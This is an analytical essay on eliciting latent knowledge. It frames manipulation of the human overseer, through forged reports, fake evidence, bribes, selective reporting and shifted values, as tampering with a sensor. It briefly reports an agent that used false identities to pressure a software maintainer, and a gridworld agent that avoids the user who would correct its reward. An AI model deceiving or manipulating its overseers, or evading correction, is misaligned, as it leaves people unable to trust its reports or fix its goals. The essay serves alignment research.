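# Manipulating the human overseer as sensor tampering in eliciting latent knowledge

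## The vault, the reporter and the person who judges

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. The knowledge is latent in that the system uses it, for instance to make predictions, but its output need not contain any of it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report also introduced what has become the standard example, a security system that tampers with its own camera.

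A capable system could also manipulate the person who watches the footage and leave the camera alone. It could persuade her, choose which true facts reach her, or steer what she looks at. Whether a solution to ELK would expose this is much less clear than in the camera case, and the 2021 report discusses it mostly in appendices and footnotes. Here, the overseer is the person or group whose judgment decides whether a plan goes ahead or an answer earns reward. A sensor is anything whose reading serves as evidence about the world, including a camera, a log file or a person's report.

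### A diamond and a camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. The right combination of its many sensors and actuators can stop even sophisticated robberies, but the owner does not know how to operate them, so an AI system does it for her. The system's core is the predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People rate these predictions, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure picks the action sequence whose predicted footage scores best.

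The owner cannot follow most of these plans and can only see how they turn out on film. The search may therefore settle on a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show an old picture. Commenting on ARC's LessWrong announcement of the report, one reader described the problem as partial observability, since the footage does not determine the state of the room. The reader added that a bad state that looks good may be easier to reach than a good one, because controlling the picture is easier than controlling everything else.

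More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible, but they don't rely on it. Extra sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and an owner who keeps adding them to protect the diamond from her own security system is in a bad position even if they work.

The proposed alternative is to draw on the predictor's own computation. If the camera will show a diamond only because a robber has tampered with it, something in that computation must reflect the tampering for the predictor to get the footage right. The owner could then question a reporter, an added part of the network that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it truthfully answers "No", she can reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. This is narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that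 people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer.

Bill Hibbard had made a similar proposal in 2012, which was to compute an agent's reward from its internal beliefs about the world, so that faked observations would earn it nothing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed this proposal in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and concluded that it works only if the reward function can accurately interpret those beliefs. ELK is, in effect, the problem of interpreting such beliefs accurately.

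### Two reporters with the same score

People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. The obvious training method therefore starts with a weak AI running the vault, so that any tampering is easy to see. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter is trained on their answers in the hope that it stays honest in harder cases.

To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and sets the person's variable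 to match, so it reports what the predictor believes in human concepts. Another, the human simulator, runs the person's own inference on only the plan and the footage, and reports what she would believe after seeing them.

Here *z* is the predictor's internal state, *a* is the plan and *v* is the footage. The direct translator answers T(*z*) and the human simulator answers H(*v*, *a*). The training labels are the person's own answers, so they equal H(*v*, *a*). If she and the predictor are both right about every training case, T(*z*) = H(*v*, *a*) on all of them and both reporters have zero loss. More data of this kind cannot distinguish the two reporters. They give different answers when the person would be wrong, and she cannot label those cases correctly.

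When the human judge mislabels a case, the human simulator scores better by reproducing the error, while the direct translator loses points for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider a training set of a billion examples, for which an error rate of one in a billion might be necessary. They think careful labelling could achieve that rate, but that the deeper obstacle is that both reporters score equally well even on perfectly labelled data.

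It is an open question whether training would find a reporter that translates what the predictor knows or one that simulates a person. Simulating a person may take less computation than it seems to, because a predictor that forecasts a world with people in it already needs a good model of people, and the reporter may be able to reuse it. Translation can also get more complicated as the predictor's net grows, while the person's net stays the same size.

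Better labellers do not obviously break the tie either. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities, and a human operator builds an attack on number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that simulates the observer gets the case wrong. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred gets it right, but would still miss an attack that depends on physics no person knows. "Human simulator" is better read as a family of reporters that differ in how good a person they simulate.

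Recent papers still use this distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains ELK through the same pair, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a solution as a training strategy that produces a capable agent that is honest even about variables its developers never observe.

### From the event to the verdict

In the vault story, the person looks at a picture at the end and is right or wrong about it. That is enough detail for the camera case, but splitting the path into stages helps show where someone could interfere with the person.

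| Stage | In the vault | An example of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The diamond stays or goes | None yet: a theft by itself deceives nobody |
| Instrument | The camera records the pedestal | A picture fixed over the lens |
| Selection | Some clips and log entries go to the owner | Selective reporting: only the genuine clips from before the theft |
| Attention | She watches part of the material closely | Control of attention: an alarm elsewhere at the critical moment |
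| Belief | She concludes that the diamond is safe | Persuasion: a plausible but false explanation of a flicker on screen |
| Values | She weighs the diamond against other things | Persuasion: a campaign to make her content with a replica |
| Verdict | She approves or rejects | A forged approval |

The human channel is the part of the path that runs through the person, made up of her attention, beliefs and values. Tampering with the observer means changing what passes through that channel so that her verdict no longer tracks what happened. Selective reporting is hard to classify because the clips are chosen outside her head but distort her judgment. Every clip is genuine and the camera works, so inspecting the equipment would reveal nothing wrong.

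Persuasion can change a person's beliefs or their values. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation because manipulation need not create false beliefs. The difference matters for ELK because an owner with a false belief about the diamond would learn something from an honest reporter, while an owner whose values have been changed could hear an honest "No, it is a replica" and still approve the plan.

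Much of the technical literature groups manipulation of the person with tampering with the hardware. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe hardware failure and manipulation of the supervisor as two ways the feedback an agent receives can differ from the true feedback. In their notation, the feedback provider returns D and the agent observes c(S, K, D), where S is the state of the world and K is the agent's query. For an automated personal assistant, S has to include the user's mental state and sources of information, and the corruption c is the gap between the preferences the user reports and the idealized ones the user had before any manipulation. The assistant might persuade users that the services it can easily automate are the important ones, persuade them to distrust sources likely to criticize it, or raise its average rating by directing their attention. Kumar and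 colleagues contrast that last, milder effect with permanently replacing the rating mechanism with one that always returns the maximum. An optimizer would have a stronger incentive to make that replacement, but it would also be easier to restrict in advance.

They also argue that permanently changing a person's preferences is equivalent to corrupting each of her reports, provided the observed feedback is the same. REALab, their simulated environment, represents both with a pair of blocks whose relative position stores the reward. Pushing one block causes a temporary error, and pushing the other causes a permanent one. An agent trained on plain reward went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples it should have collected. This is decent evidence about incentives, but weak evidence about how easily people can be influenced. The equivalence also seems right only from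 the agent's side, because an overseer whose report was corrupted can still object later, but she may see no reason to object if her preferences were changed.

Other work focuses on protecting the measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) outlines a scheme in which a human overseer receives robust and redundant measurements of all the relevant effects of an AI system's actions, and the system is trained not to tamper with them. The paper describes this as a very important special case of ELK. Even complete success would protect the measurements only until they reached the overseer, and would not protect her attention, beliefs or values from manipulation.

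### Three places where a person can stand

The word "overseer" also hides three jobs, which the same person may do at different times.

As a labeller, she answers questions during training, and her answers become the reporter's training targets. Everitt and colleagues call influence on the data that trains a reward function "feedback tampering", and the same worry applies to the data that trains a reporter. If tampering leads her to make a mistake, the reporter can learn it and repeat it in cases she never saw.

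When the human overseer acts as an inspector, she is part of the predicted future, in which she walks to the vault, looks at the pedestal and reports what she found. Christiano and colleagues count this visitor as an important kind of sensor. In their worst case, the vault, probably together with other AI systems, incapacitates her and writes the report itself. Everitt and colleagues' scheme would classify this as tampering with the input to the reward function, like holding a picture in front of a camera.

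As a judge, the owner looks at forecasts before the vault has done anything, which protects her in one respect. Everitt and colleagues write the objective of an ordinary agent as a sum of rewards R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the standard of evaluation in force at that time. Such an agent can gain by changing the later standard. Under current-RF (reward function) optimization, an agent planning at time k instead maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), so it judges the whole simulated future by today's standard. Christiano and colleagues note that the SmartVault works like this. A plan that makes next year's owner fond of fakes scores no higher for it, because today's owner does the scoring.

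Everitt and colleagues note that this protection has limits. An agent that anticipates a change of standard may try to prevent it. In their gridworld example, an agent that starts with a mistaken reward for rocks avoids the user who would correct that reward and keeps gathering rocks. The argument also assumes that the score depends on the state of the world and not on the standard that will be in force later. If a judge says "I will accept the plan if the inspector is happy with it", the score depends on the inspector's later standard, and the plan can gain by changing the inspector's mind.

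Judging early also doesn't protect her from the forecast itself. The search compares many predicted futures and keeps the one she rates highest, and some will rate highly because they mislead her, even if nobody intends it. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback mechanism from one that fails to maintain it, so they measure the amount of corruption instead.

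### Copying a mistaken belief and causing one

A human simulator is a reporter that copies a person's mistaken belief, while tampering with the observer is something a plan does in the world that can cause such a belief. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a person who is wrong, but either can occur without the other. An accident may misinform the owner without any tampering, and a human simulator would then repeat her error. A plan may also deceive her when the reporter is a direct translator, which would then contradict what she thinks she sees.

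Deceptive plans are more dangerous when the reporter is a human simulator. Suppose that the owner approves a plan when the footage convinces her that the diamond is safe and the reporter confirms it. A human simulator's answer is H(*v*, *a*), the conclusion she has already drawn, so it rules out no plan that she would have approved without it, yet it gives her a second, apparently independent reason for confidence. A direct translator would rule out every plan for which T(*z*) is "No". With the human simulator, a plan that deceives the owner passes both checks, and the search will choose such a plan whenever its forecast scores higher than that of a plan that actually protects the diamond.

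Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which the reporter's flaw creates a motive for tampering. One of their proposed remedies favours reporters that can answer early in the predictor's computation, in the hope that the predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. This can fail if a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the camera is rigged, the owner will believe the diamond is safe whether or not he goes on to steal it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict her belief will therefore answer that the diamond is safe. They add in a footnote that the vault itself might tamper with the camera in this way, because only that kind of tampering would lead the reporter to give this answer.

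The same thing can happen with a person in place of the camera. Suppose the predicted footage shows a trusted guard convincingly explaining that the empty patch on the pedestal is a reflection. The human simulator applies the owner's reasoning to everything in the footage, including the guard's speech, and answers "Yes". The direct translator answers "No". So far, the guard has the same effect as a doctored lens.

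Suppose instead that the diamond stays where it is, and the plan manipulates the owner until she wants to give it away. Both reporters answer "Yes" to the question about the pedestal, and both are correct. To learn that something had gone wrong, she would have to ask about herself, and it is doubtful that her question would have the plain answer that narrow elicitation requires. Which kinds of tampering with people would a solution to ELK reveal, and what makes a person different from an instrument?

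## An inspector sent into the vault: how a person differs from a camera

An owner who does not trust the camera can send an inspector into the vault, the human sensor that Christiano and colleagues describe. Before approving a plan, the owner can read the inspector's predicted report, "safe" or "not safe", and ask the reporter what would lead the inspector to give it.

A plan can corrupt the inspector's report in much the same ways it can corrupt a camera's picture. It can also manipulate her loyalty, her beliefs or her idea of what "safe" means, none of which a camera has.

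### From a false feed to controlled neurons

Christiano and colleagues imagine footage in which people look safe and happy, and list ways it could mislead. The data may not come from the camera, or the camera's photodetectors may fail. The camera may work but face a moving picture. It may film automata built to look like people, or real people who are only acting happy. In the last case they list, the original people are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

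The tampering on this list ranges from the wiring to the inside of a person's head. In each case the scene looks normal only because someone did extra work to make it so. A video could show almost anything, so if it shows people going about their business, someone chose to make it show that. A solution to ELK has to distinguish the ordinary history from all of these, but it does not have to describe what happened instead. Christiano and colleagues would accept a reporter that attributes the scene to chance, since the owner would at least learn that the ordinary explanation is false.

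The example of a man called Bob shows where this requirement stops. Alice asks him for a random number and he says "7". If tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards 7, a reporter may still give "randomness" as the reason, because nobody had a better explanation that the machines made false. Then Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". A listener would explain this by saying that Bob knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that knew this and produces the answer for him, it is unambiguously wrong to say that he answered "because he learned the answer in school".

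An inspector who reports "safe" is like Bob saying "Paris". The owner assumes that she saw the diamond and wrote down what she saw. That assumption can be false even if her neurons are working normally, because someone can bribe her or argue her into a false report without any exotic technology.

### Four ways to get the word "safe"

In each of these cases the diamond has left the pedestal, the predicted report says "safe", and the reporter is a direct translator. (Reports that are true but leave things out raise problems of their own.)

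**A forged report.** The vault locks the inspector in a corridor and writes a report of "safe" in her name. The owner can ask "Did the inspector write this?" or "Did she see the pedestal?", and both questions have clear answers. The more direct question, "Is the diamond there?", may be less reliable. The essay *Is ELK enough?* considers plans that take control of the sensors and never give it up, and argues that a competent but "lazy" predictor could then lead to a "Yes" about the diamond whatever happens to it. The predictor can forecast a forged report without tracking the diamond, but it presumably still has to represent the forgery, so the question about authorship seems safer.

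**A fake diamond.** The inspector looks carefully and honestly reports what she believes, but the diamond in front of her is a replica. She needs to be asked whether it is the same stone that was there yesterday. Christiano and colleagues discuss a chair that someone swaps at 7:05 for an identical-looking one. Saying that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it would be unambiguously wrong, even if the swap relied on principles no human understands.

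If the vault built the replica out of carbon, atom by atom, "Is it a real diamond?" might have no clear answer. They say the same of a strawberry that an AI builds from scratch, and suggest asking instead whether it came from a plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. The owner could similarly trace the stone back to the day she bought it. More tests by the inspector might not help. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes hypothetical tiny machines that replace the objects in a room with fakes and imitate the result of almost any experiment. If someone breaks a fake egg, the machines simulate the crack and make a yolk on demand.

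A bribed inspector sees an empty pedestal and writes "safe" for money. This may be the easiest case, because a person in the story already knows the truth. There are clear answers to whether the diamond is there, whether she believes what she wrote, and whether anyone paid her to write it. The last question is harder to answer if the vault's operator tends to rehire agreeable inspectors and nobody ever mentions the report. People could disagree about whether that is a bribe, but there would still be a clear answer to whether she believes her report.

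**A looser standard.** On the way in, the vault's assistant tells the inspector that a well-insured diamond in a partner's building is safer than one on a pedestal. She thinks it over, agrees, and writes "safe". An honest reporter still answers "No" to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and that is enough for the owner if she thinks to ask. The answer to "Is the diamond safe?" now depends on whose standard the reporter applies. If the owner asks "Did someone argue the inspector out of her old standard?", the honest answer is "Yes", but it would also be "Yes" if the argument had been a good one. The owner wants to know whether the inspector would still accept the argument after hearing the other side and taking her time, and there may be no definite fact about that for the predictor to have learned. Christiano and colleagues say narrow elicitation does not cover this kind of case, in which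 someone cleverly manipulates a person into a position they wouldn't really endorse.

The owner can partly solve this problem by having the inspector write down her standard in advance. The question is then narrow again, because it asks only whether the vault meets the definition she signed on Monday. This should work well for a diamond, but less well for a question such as whether the people of a city are living good lives, because nobody could write down the whole definition. Fixing the definition also prevents the inspector from revising it in response to good arguments. If she learns on Tuesday that the pedestal stands under a leaking pipe, the diamond may still count as safe under Monday's definition.

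### What the report is worth

Suppose the owner is 90% confident, before the visit, that the diamond is safe. An honest inspector says "safe" in 98% of the cases where it is, and in 5% of those where it is not, perhaps because she sometimes takes glass for diamond. By Bayes' rule, hearing "safe" raises the owner's confidence to

0.90 × 0.98 / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.882 / 0.887 ≈ 99.4%.

Now suppose tampering raises the 5% to 90%, so that the inspector almost always misses or conceals a theft. Then "safe" supports only

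0.882 / (0.882 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.882 / 0.972 ≈ 90.7%.

The report changes the owner's confidence that the diamond is in the vault by less than one percentage point, so it is almost useless. An owner who does not know about the tampering still ends up 99.4% confident. She puts the risk that the diamond is gone at 0.6%, when it is 9.3%, about sixteen times as high.

Tampering also makes an alarm weaker evidence. "Not safe" from the honest inspector would cut the owner's confidence to about 16%. From an inspector who reports only one theft in ten, it would cut confidence only to about 64%, because a larger share of that inspector's alarms are false. Even a modest suspicion of tampering nearly triples the risk that remains after a report of "safe". If the owner thinks that one theft in ten would come with tampering of this kind, the chance that a theft is reported as "safe" rises from 5% to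 13.5%, and the report supports only 98.5% confidence.

A camera with the same error rates would give the same numbers. A person differs from a camera in how the owner could find out that the error rate has risen from 5% to 90%. With a camera, she can remove the diamond a few hundred times and count how often the picture still shows it. She can also test the inspector with staged thefts, but the result holds only as long as nobody manipulates the inspector between the test and the visit.

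Another problem with the looser standard is that the owner and the inspector no longer agree about which verdicts count toward the 5% error rate. By her new standard, the insured stone is safe and her accuracy hasn't changed.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An inspector's beliefs can't be checked the way a scale is checked with a known weight, because nobody knows what she would have believed if no one had influenced her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reviews several attempts to define such a baseline. Using a person's initial state treats everything they learn as damage. Estimating how they would have changed without the system is better, but "without the system" is hard to define. For a recommender on a social network, it could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. An inspector who had not met the vault's assistant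 would have talked to a guard or read the brochure, and either might have changed her mind.

The owner also can't forbid all influence on the inspector. Anyone who alters a camera's picture before it reaches the screen probably has bad intentions, but an inspector does her job better if someone tells her that the light in the vault makes glass look like diamond. If no argument could change her mind, she would be useless in any situation her instructions didn't cover.

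A person's values raise a different difficulty because they help determine both what a plan should achieve and whether it has succeeded. A cracked lens changes what the owner sees but not what she wants. If a plan changes what she wants, it is no longer obvious that the plan has failed. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) notes that a learning system may alter a user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, for example by making the user more inclined to give high ratings.

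*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses "feedback gaming" for exploiting a flaw in how a user judges, and suggests "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to the user's preferences or values. The fake diamond is gaming in this sense, and the looser standard is closer to tampering. The paper notes that the gaming it observed could also be described mathematically as a change to the user's reward function, so the distinction depends partly on framing.

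Tampering with a person can also affect how other sensors' readings are interpreted. A picture over the camera's lens doesn't affect the scale under the pedestal, but an inspector who has come to believe that the scale always drifts will explain away its reading, and the next one too. The owner may think she has three independent pieces of evidence when all three depend on the same altered belief.

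Adding inspectors helps only if they don't share a weakness. If two honest inspectors who make mistakes independently both say "safe", the owner's confidence rises to 99.97%. If a single argument persuades both of them in 90% of thefts, always together, two reports of "safe" leave it at about 90.6%, slightly less than one report did. Cameras of the same make share faults too, but the owner can buy another make. Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that all humans use the same model of the world, but note that when people understand different things, collecting labels from many of them generally works better.

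Some evidence suggests that people differ in what persuades them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either talking with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or reading information cards. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied between topics and between countries. That is a reason to choose inspectors of different backgrounds, though the owner might say it is no more than that, since differences between national averages offer little protection against a plan that fits a separate argument to each inspector.

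### What an inspector can do that a camera cannot

A camera with a picture over its lens keeps recording the picture, but an inspector can find it odd that the assistant talks so much about insurance. She can come back at night, ask to see the other building, or call the insurer. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* described an agent that, during a cyber test, used false identities to press a real software maintainer to accept harmful code, which the maintainer refused to do.

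The owner can also warn the inspector about manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies an interface that discloses manipulation to users while they talk to a manipulative AI system, and measures how far their beliefs shift. Even an imperfect warning can help. Suppose it cuts the share of thefts the inspector misses from 90% to 30%, but also makes her so wary that she recognizes a safe diamond only 80% of the time. If she then reported "safe", the probability that the diamond was safe would be 96%, compared with 90.7% without the warning. These figures are invented, and they assume that the warning makes her more suspicious of bad arguments than of good ones.

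An inspector also needs something to prompt her doubt. A bribed inspector has no reason to investigate, and an inspector facing a perfect replica has no clue that anything is wrong. Under the looser standard, the clue is that someone tried to change her mind, but she may take that as a sign of good service.

### Which of the four is manipulation?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a common definition of manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues focus on the process, and define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. They distinguish it from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options.

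*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* breaks manipulation into four criteria. An incentive exists if influencing a person raises a system's training reward or, in the vault's case, the plan's score. A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The paper draws on a counterfactual definition of harm, in which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it.

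| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged report | Yes | Yes | Hidden from the owner; the inspector's beliefs play no part | To the owner, and to the inspector if she is hurt |
| Fake diamond | Yes | Yes | Hidden from both | To the owner |
| Bribe | Yes | Yes | Hidden from the owner only | To the owner; the inspector gains |
| Looser standard | Yes | Yes | The argument is open, the reason for choosing it may not be | Depends on the standard |

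Incentive and intent do not distinguish between the four cases. The search favours any plan that ends in "safe", so there is an incentive for all four, and an equal one for showing the inspector the real diamond in good light. The paper cites Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent, which requires that the system performed the action, had alternatives, and expected the action to serve its goals at least as well as any of them. A thorough search meets these conditions for whatever plan it selects, honest or not. The two criteria can therefore be used to rule out an accident, such as a reflection that happens to fool the inspector, but not to distinguish a good purpose from a bad one.

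Covertness is a more useful criterion, if we specify whom the plan hides something from. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* classifies influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it and as coercion otherwise. By that test, a bribed inspector is not being manipulated, because the inspector knows about the bribe, and only the owner is deceived. This seems right, because the owner is the overseer and gives the verdict.

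The test is less convincing for the looser standard. The inspector hears the argument and agrees, knowing that the assistant wants to convince her, but she may not know that the search compared a thousand arguments and kept the one that would work on her. The paper points out that people can be ignorant of a system's decision procedure, its training or its very existence, and says it is unclear which of these should count. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two together closely. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* asks whether the objective is hidden, so it would count the conversation as manipulation if she took the assistant for a neutral guide. Akbulut and colleagues would look at whether the argument misrepresented the facts or exploited a bias, so they could reach a different verdict on the same conversation.

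The owner could count the manipulative cues in a transcript of the assistant's conversation with the inspector. This would reveal something about the assistant's conduct, but it might not show whether the inspector's report was still reliable. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal in both of their experimental conditions, and in one they also told it to use specific manipulative cues. They counted the cues it produced, and the frequency of these cues did not consistently predict whether participants changed their minds. Their measure of success also includes people who changed their minds for good reasons.

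Judging harm is circular when the inspector has adopted a looser standard, because the answer depends on which standard we use. The plan has lost the diamond by her old standard but improved its position by her new one. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this choice with the notion of process harm, which means that manipulation harms a person by subverting their deliberation, even if the outcome is fine. But we can apply this notion only if we already know that the conversation was manipulation.

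### Whether protecting people would be easier

Protecting the inspector and adding sensors might not avoid these questions. The Alignment Research Center's post considers one such scheme, in which people hold some sensors out of the predictor's training and consult them when labeling cases, much like a surprise inspection. According to the post, the reporter could learn to predict the held-out sensors too, and report what a person would conclude from all the sensors. The AI system might notice the held-out sensors or infer their existence from the owner's past behavior.

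In the comments, a reader asked whether a tampered result is any worse than an untampered one if people can never tell the difference and their own sanity hasn't been compromised. The reader suggested that, as long as nobody corrupts the humans, one could keep adding sensors until the difference between fooling them all and being honest stopped mattering. A commenter in the exchange thought that protecting human sanity and using held-out sensors might be easier than solving ELK in general, "though maybe not?", but admitted to not having thought about it much. Someone replying on ARC's behalf said that this is in some sense exactly what ARC wants to do, and is why it is content with narrow elicitation. Some sensor tampering would still matter, because one has to ensure that there really are happy people deliberating about what to do, not just cameras showing them.

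That reply deals well with the forged report, where the question is whether the inspector is there. The condition about sanity is harder to meet than it sounds. The bribed inspector is sane, and so, by most tests, is the one who accepted the argument about insurance. "Not corrupted" must therefore mean both honest and free of influences she would not endorse, which brings back the question that narrow elicitation leaves out.

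Experiments on the inspector would have problems too. The post discusses a test that treats a state as suspicious if a short sequence of actions would reveal tampering. In its example, 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to undo, so the test needs 10 steps to expose 200 steps of tampering but 100 to expose 1,100. The most thoroughly tampered state can therefore look the safest. The owner might similarly measure how long it takes to talk the inspector out of her verdict. A careless inspector would change her mind quickly, while one whom the assistant had manipulated for weeks might hold out as long as one who had seen the diamond.

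## An advertisement that changes a person's values years later

Christiano and colleagues expected cases in which somebody talks a person into a view she would not really endorse. Under their proposal, in the appendices to the 2021 report, the AI has to reveal only plain facts about possible futures and does not have to detect the manipulation. The way a person compares those futures is supposed to protect against it.

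### What narrow elicitation has to reveal

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" counts a solution as successful if the trained model never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer. The report has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on a list of signs. The question should be about something definite in the world, and the person asking should roughly understand how that thing shows up. The AI should understand how she uses the words, and it should do worse at its own task if it ignores the thing she is asking about. If all of this holds and the answer is still wrong, the method has failed.

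Suppose the predicted footage shows cheerful people, but everyone is dead. The question "Are those people alive?" meets every criterion on the list, so narrow elicitation has to answer it correctly. It has to distinguish this future from one in which people really are safe for reasons nobody can understand.

As with Bob's random number, the AI may attribute to chance whatever the person cannot model, even when it is part of a clever plan. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a virus that slowly changes someone's long-term values but has few visible short-term effects.

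A person's concepts don't have to be scientifically correct for an AI to answer questions in terms of them. Suppose an AI knows about viruses but works for people who think miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the pattern people call miasma has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma was not the cause. "Brainwashing" may be a similar concept. It fits a forced confession well enough, but few people have any pattern in mind for an influence that takes years to show.

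Ambitious elicitation would cover such influences, since it would also reveal whether something the person wouldn't approve of had affected her decision. Christiano and colleagues think the approaches in their report probably cannot achieve this. They therefore look for a way around the problem, but concede that if none exists, it may be better to work on methods that could scale to ambitious elicitation.

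"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses an analogy with the vault to suggest that the narrow version may be enough. If AI systems can keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can work out later what they want. The important questions also shouldn't be borderline in a world that is going well, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. The argument is weakest where it relies on people becoming wiser, since someone could interfere with that process while everybody stays alive and healthy.

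### Choosing whom to trust tomorrow

"How good are the consequences of this plan?" lies well outside narrow elicitation. The person asking may also be unable to understand a full answer, which might turn, for example, on whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues turn to indirect normativity, which means specifying a goal by describing a process that would work out what the goal should be. Their process is a chain of delegation:

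1. The AI considers a range of possible worlds, for example one for each action it could take. Each contains people whom the user could trust to decide for her. Usually this is the user herself a day later.
2. She compares these people. In one world the AI locks the door tonight, and in another it doesn't. Through ELK she asks what happens to her in each over the next 24 hours, and learns that in one of them she misses a meal. She delegates to the version of herself who was fed. She judges only what happened to that person, and leaves the long run out of it.
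3. Her choice, H₁, picks a further delegate, H₂, from the same set of worlds. H₂ picks H₃, and so on. H₁ does not exist yet, so the AI has to predict whom H₁ would pick.
4. After a long sequence, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

The user might choose somebody else instead of a version of herself if she were about to die, or if she thought that person would decide more wisely. In a more realistic version, each delegate would also say how much they like what is happening in the world, and would choose between probability distributions over futures, because no action has a certain outcome.

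The AI needs to know little about what people will eventually value. It has to keep them safe, acquire flexible resources and influence, and keep both until people have decided what they value. Christiano and colleagues assume that keeping people safe and fairly happy in the meantime is relatively easy, and that the people in the chain are basically reasonable.

Manipulation threatens each step. If the AI overlooks an outside persuader when it lists the possible worlds, the same persuasion may be present in all of them, so comparing them won't reveal it. During the comparison, the user can see a missed meal, but she may see nothing wrong with a conversation that shifted her values. H₁ then chooses H₂ with the shifted values, and the AI passes them down the chain by predicting those choices correctly. A plan can also score well by producing a final delegate who is easy to please.

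Christiano and colleagues accept the risk that small errors will accumulate. They argue that people without AI also hand their decisions to the next day's self every night, and that their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same kind of chain. This is a fair reply if the errors are accidental. If each handover had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error that nobody later corrected, five years of daily handovers would carry a risk of about 17%, which a person might reasonably accept. The reply is weaker if somebody is causing the errors, because a persuader needs to influence only one of those 1,826 handovers and can choose which one.

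### Ten seconds of advertising

In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible picks a ten-second advertisement, and someone watches it. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and spends much of their time making them. Nothing during those five years looks wrong to the viewer. If the AI judges outcomes by what the viewer concludes after careful thought, it will rate a world full of paperclips as excellent and have no reason to warn the viewer about the advertisement.

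Christiano and colleagues answer by considering the viewer's position before the broadcast. The viewer could have seen many other advertisements and had no strong preference between them. Almost all of the viewer's future selves who saw a different one think the paperclip world is bad. Christiano and colleagues argue that this kind of manipulation is rare by default, since it happens only when someone selects an action very carefully. The viewer can therefore average over the futures that look equally good today, without knowing how the manipulation worked or even that there was any.

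Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements, and exactly one makes the viewer love paperclips. The future self who saw that one gives the paperclip world a score of 1, and the other 999 give it 0. Judged by the manipulated self, the paperclip world scores 1. Judged by the average, it scores

(1 × 1 + 999 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.001.

If the 999 others rate an ordinary future 0.9 and the convert rates it 0, its average is about 0.899, far above the paperclip world's. With these ratings, the paperclip world would have the higher average only if at least 474 of the 1,000 advertisements made converts.

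ELK has a modest but necessary role here, which is to get honest answers to factual questions. An honest reporter can answer "If she watches this advertisement, will she be making paperclips in five years?" Nobody has to ask it whether the advertisement was manipulative, because that is assessed separately by comparing futures.

The result depends heavily on how one weights the possible futures. If the marketer buys nearly every advertising slot and the viewer has a 99% chance of seeing the paperclip advertisement, an average weighted by likelihood gives the paperclip world a score of 0.99. The average has to cover the advertisements the viewer could have seen, regardless of how likely the marketer has made each one. Weighting every advertisement equally doesn't fix the problem either, because the marketer could produce thousands of variants of the one that works.

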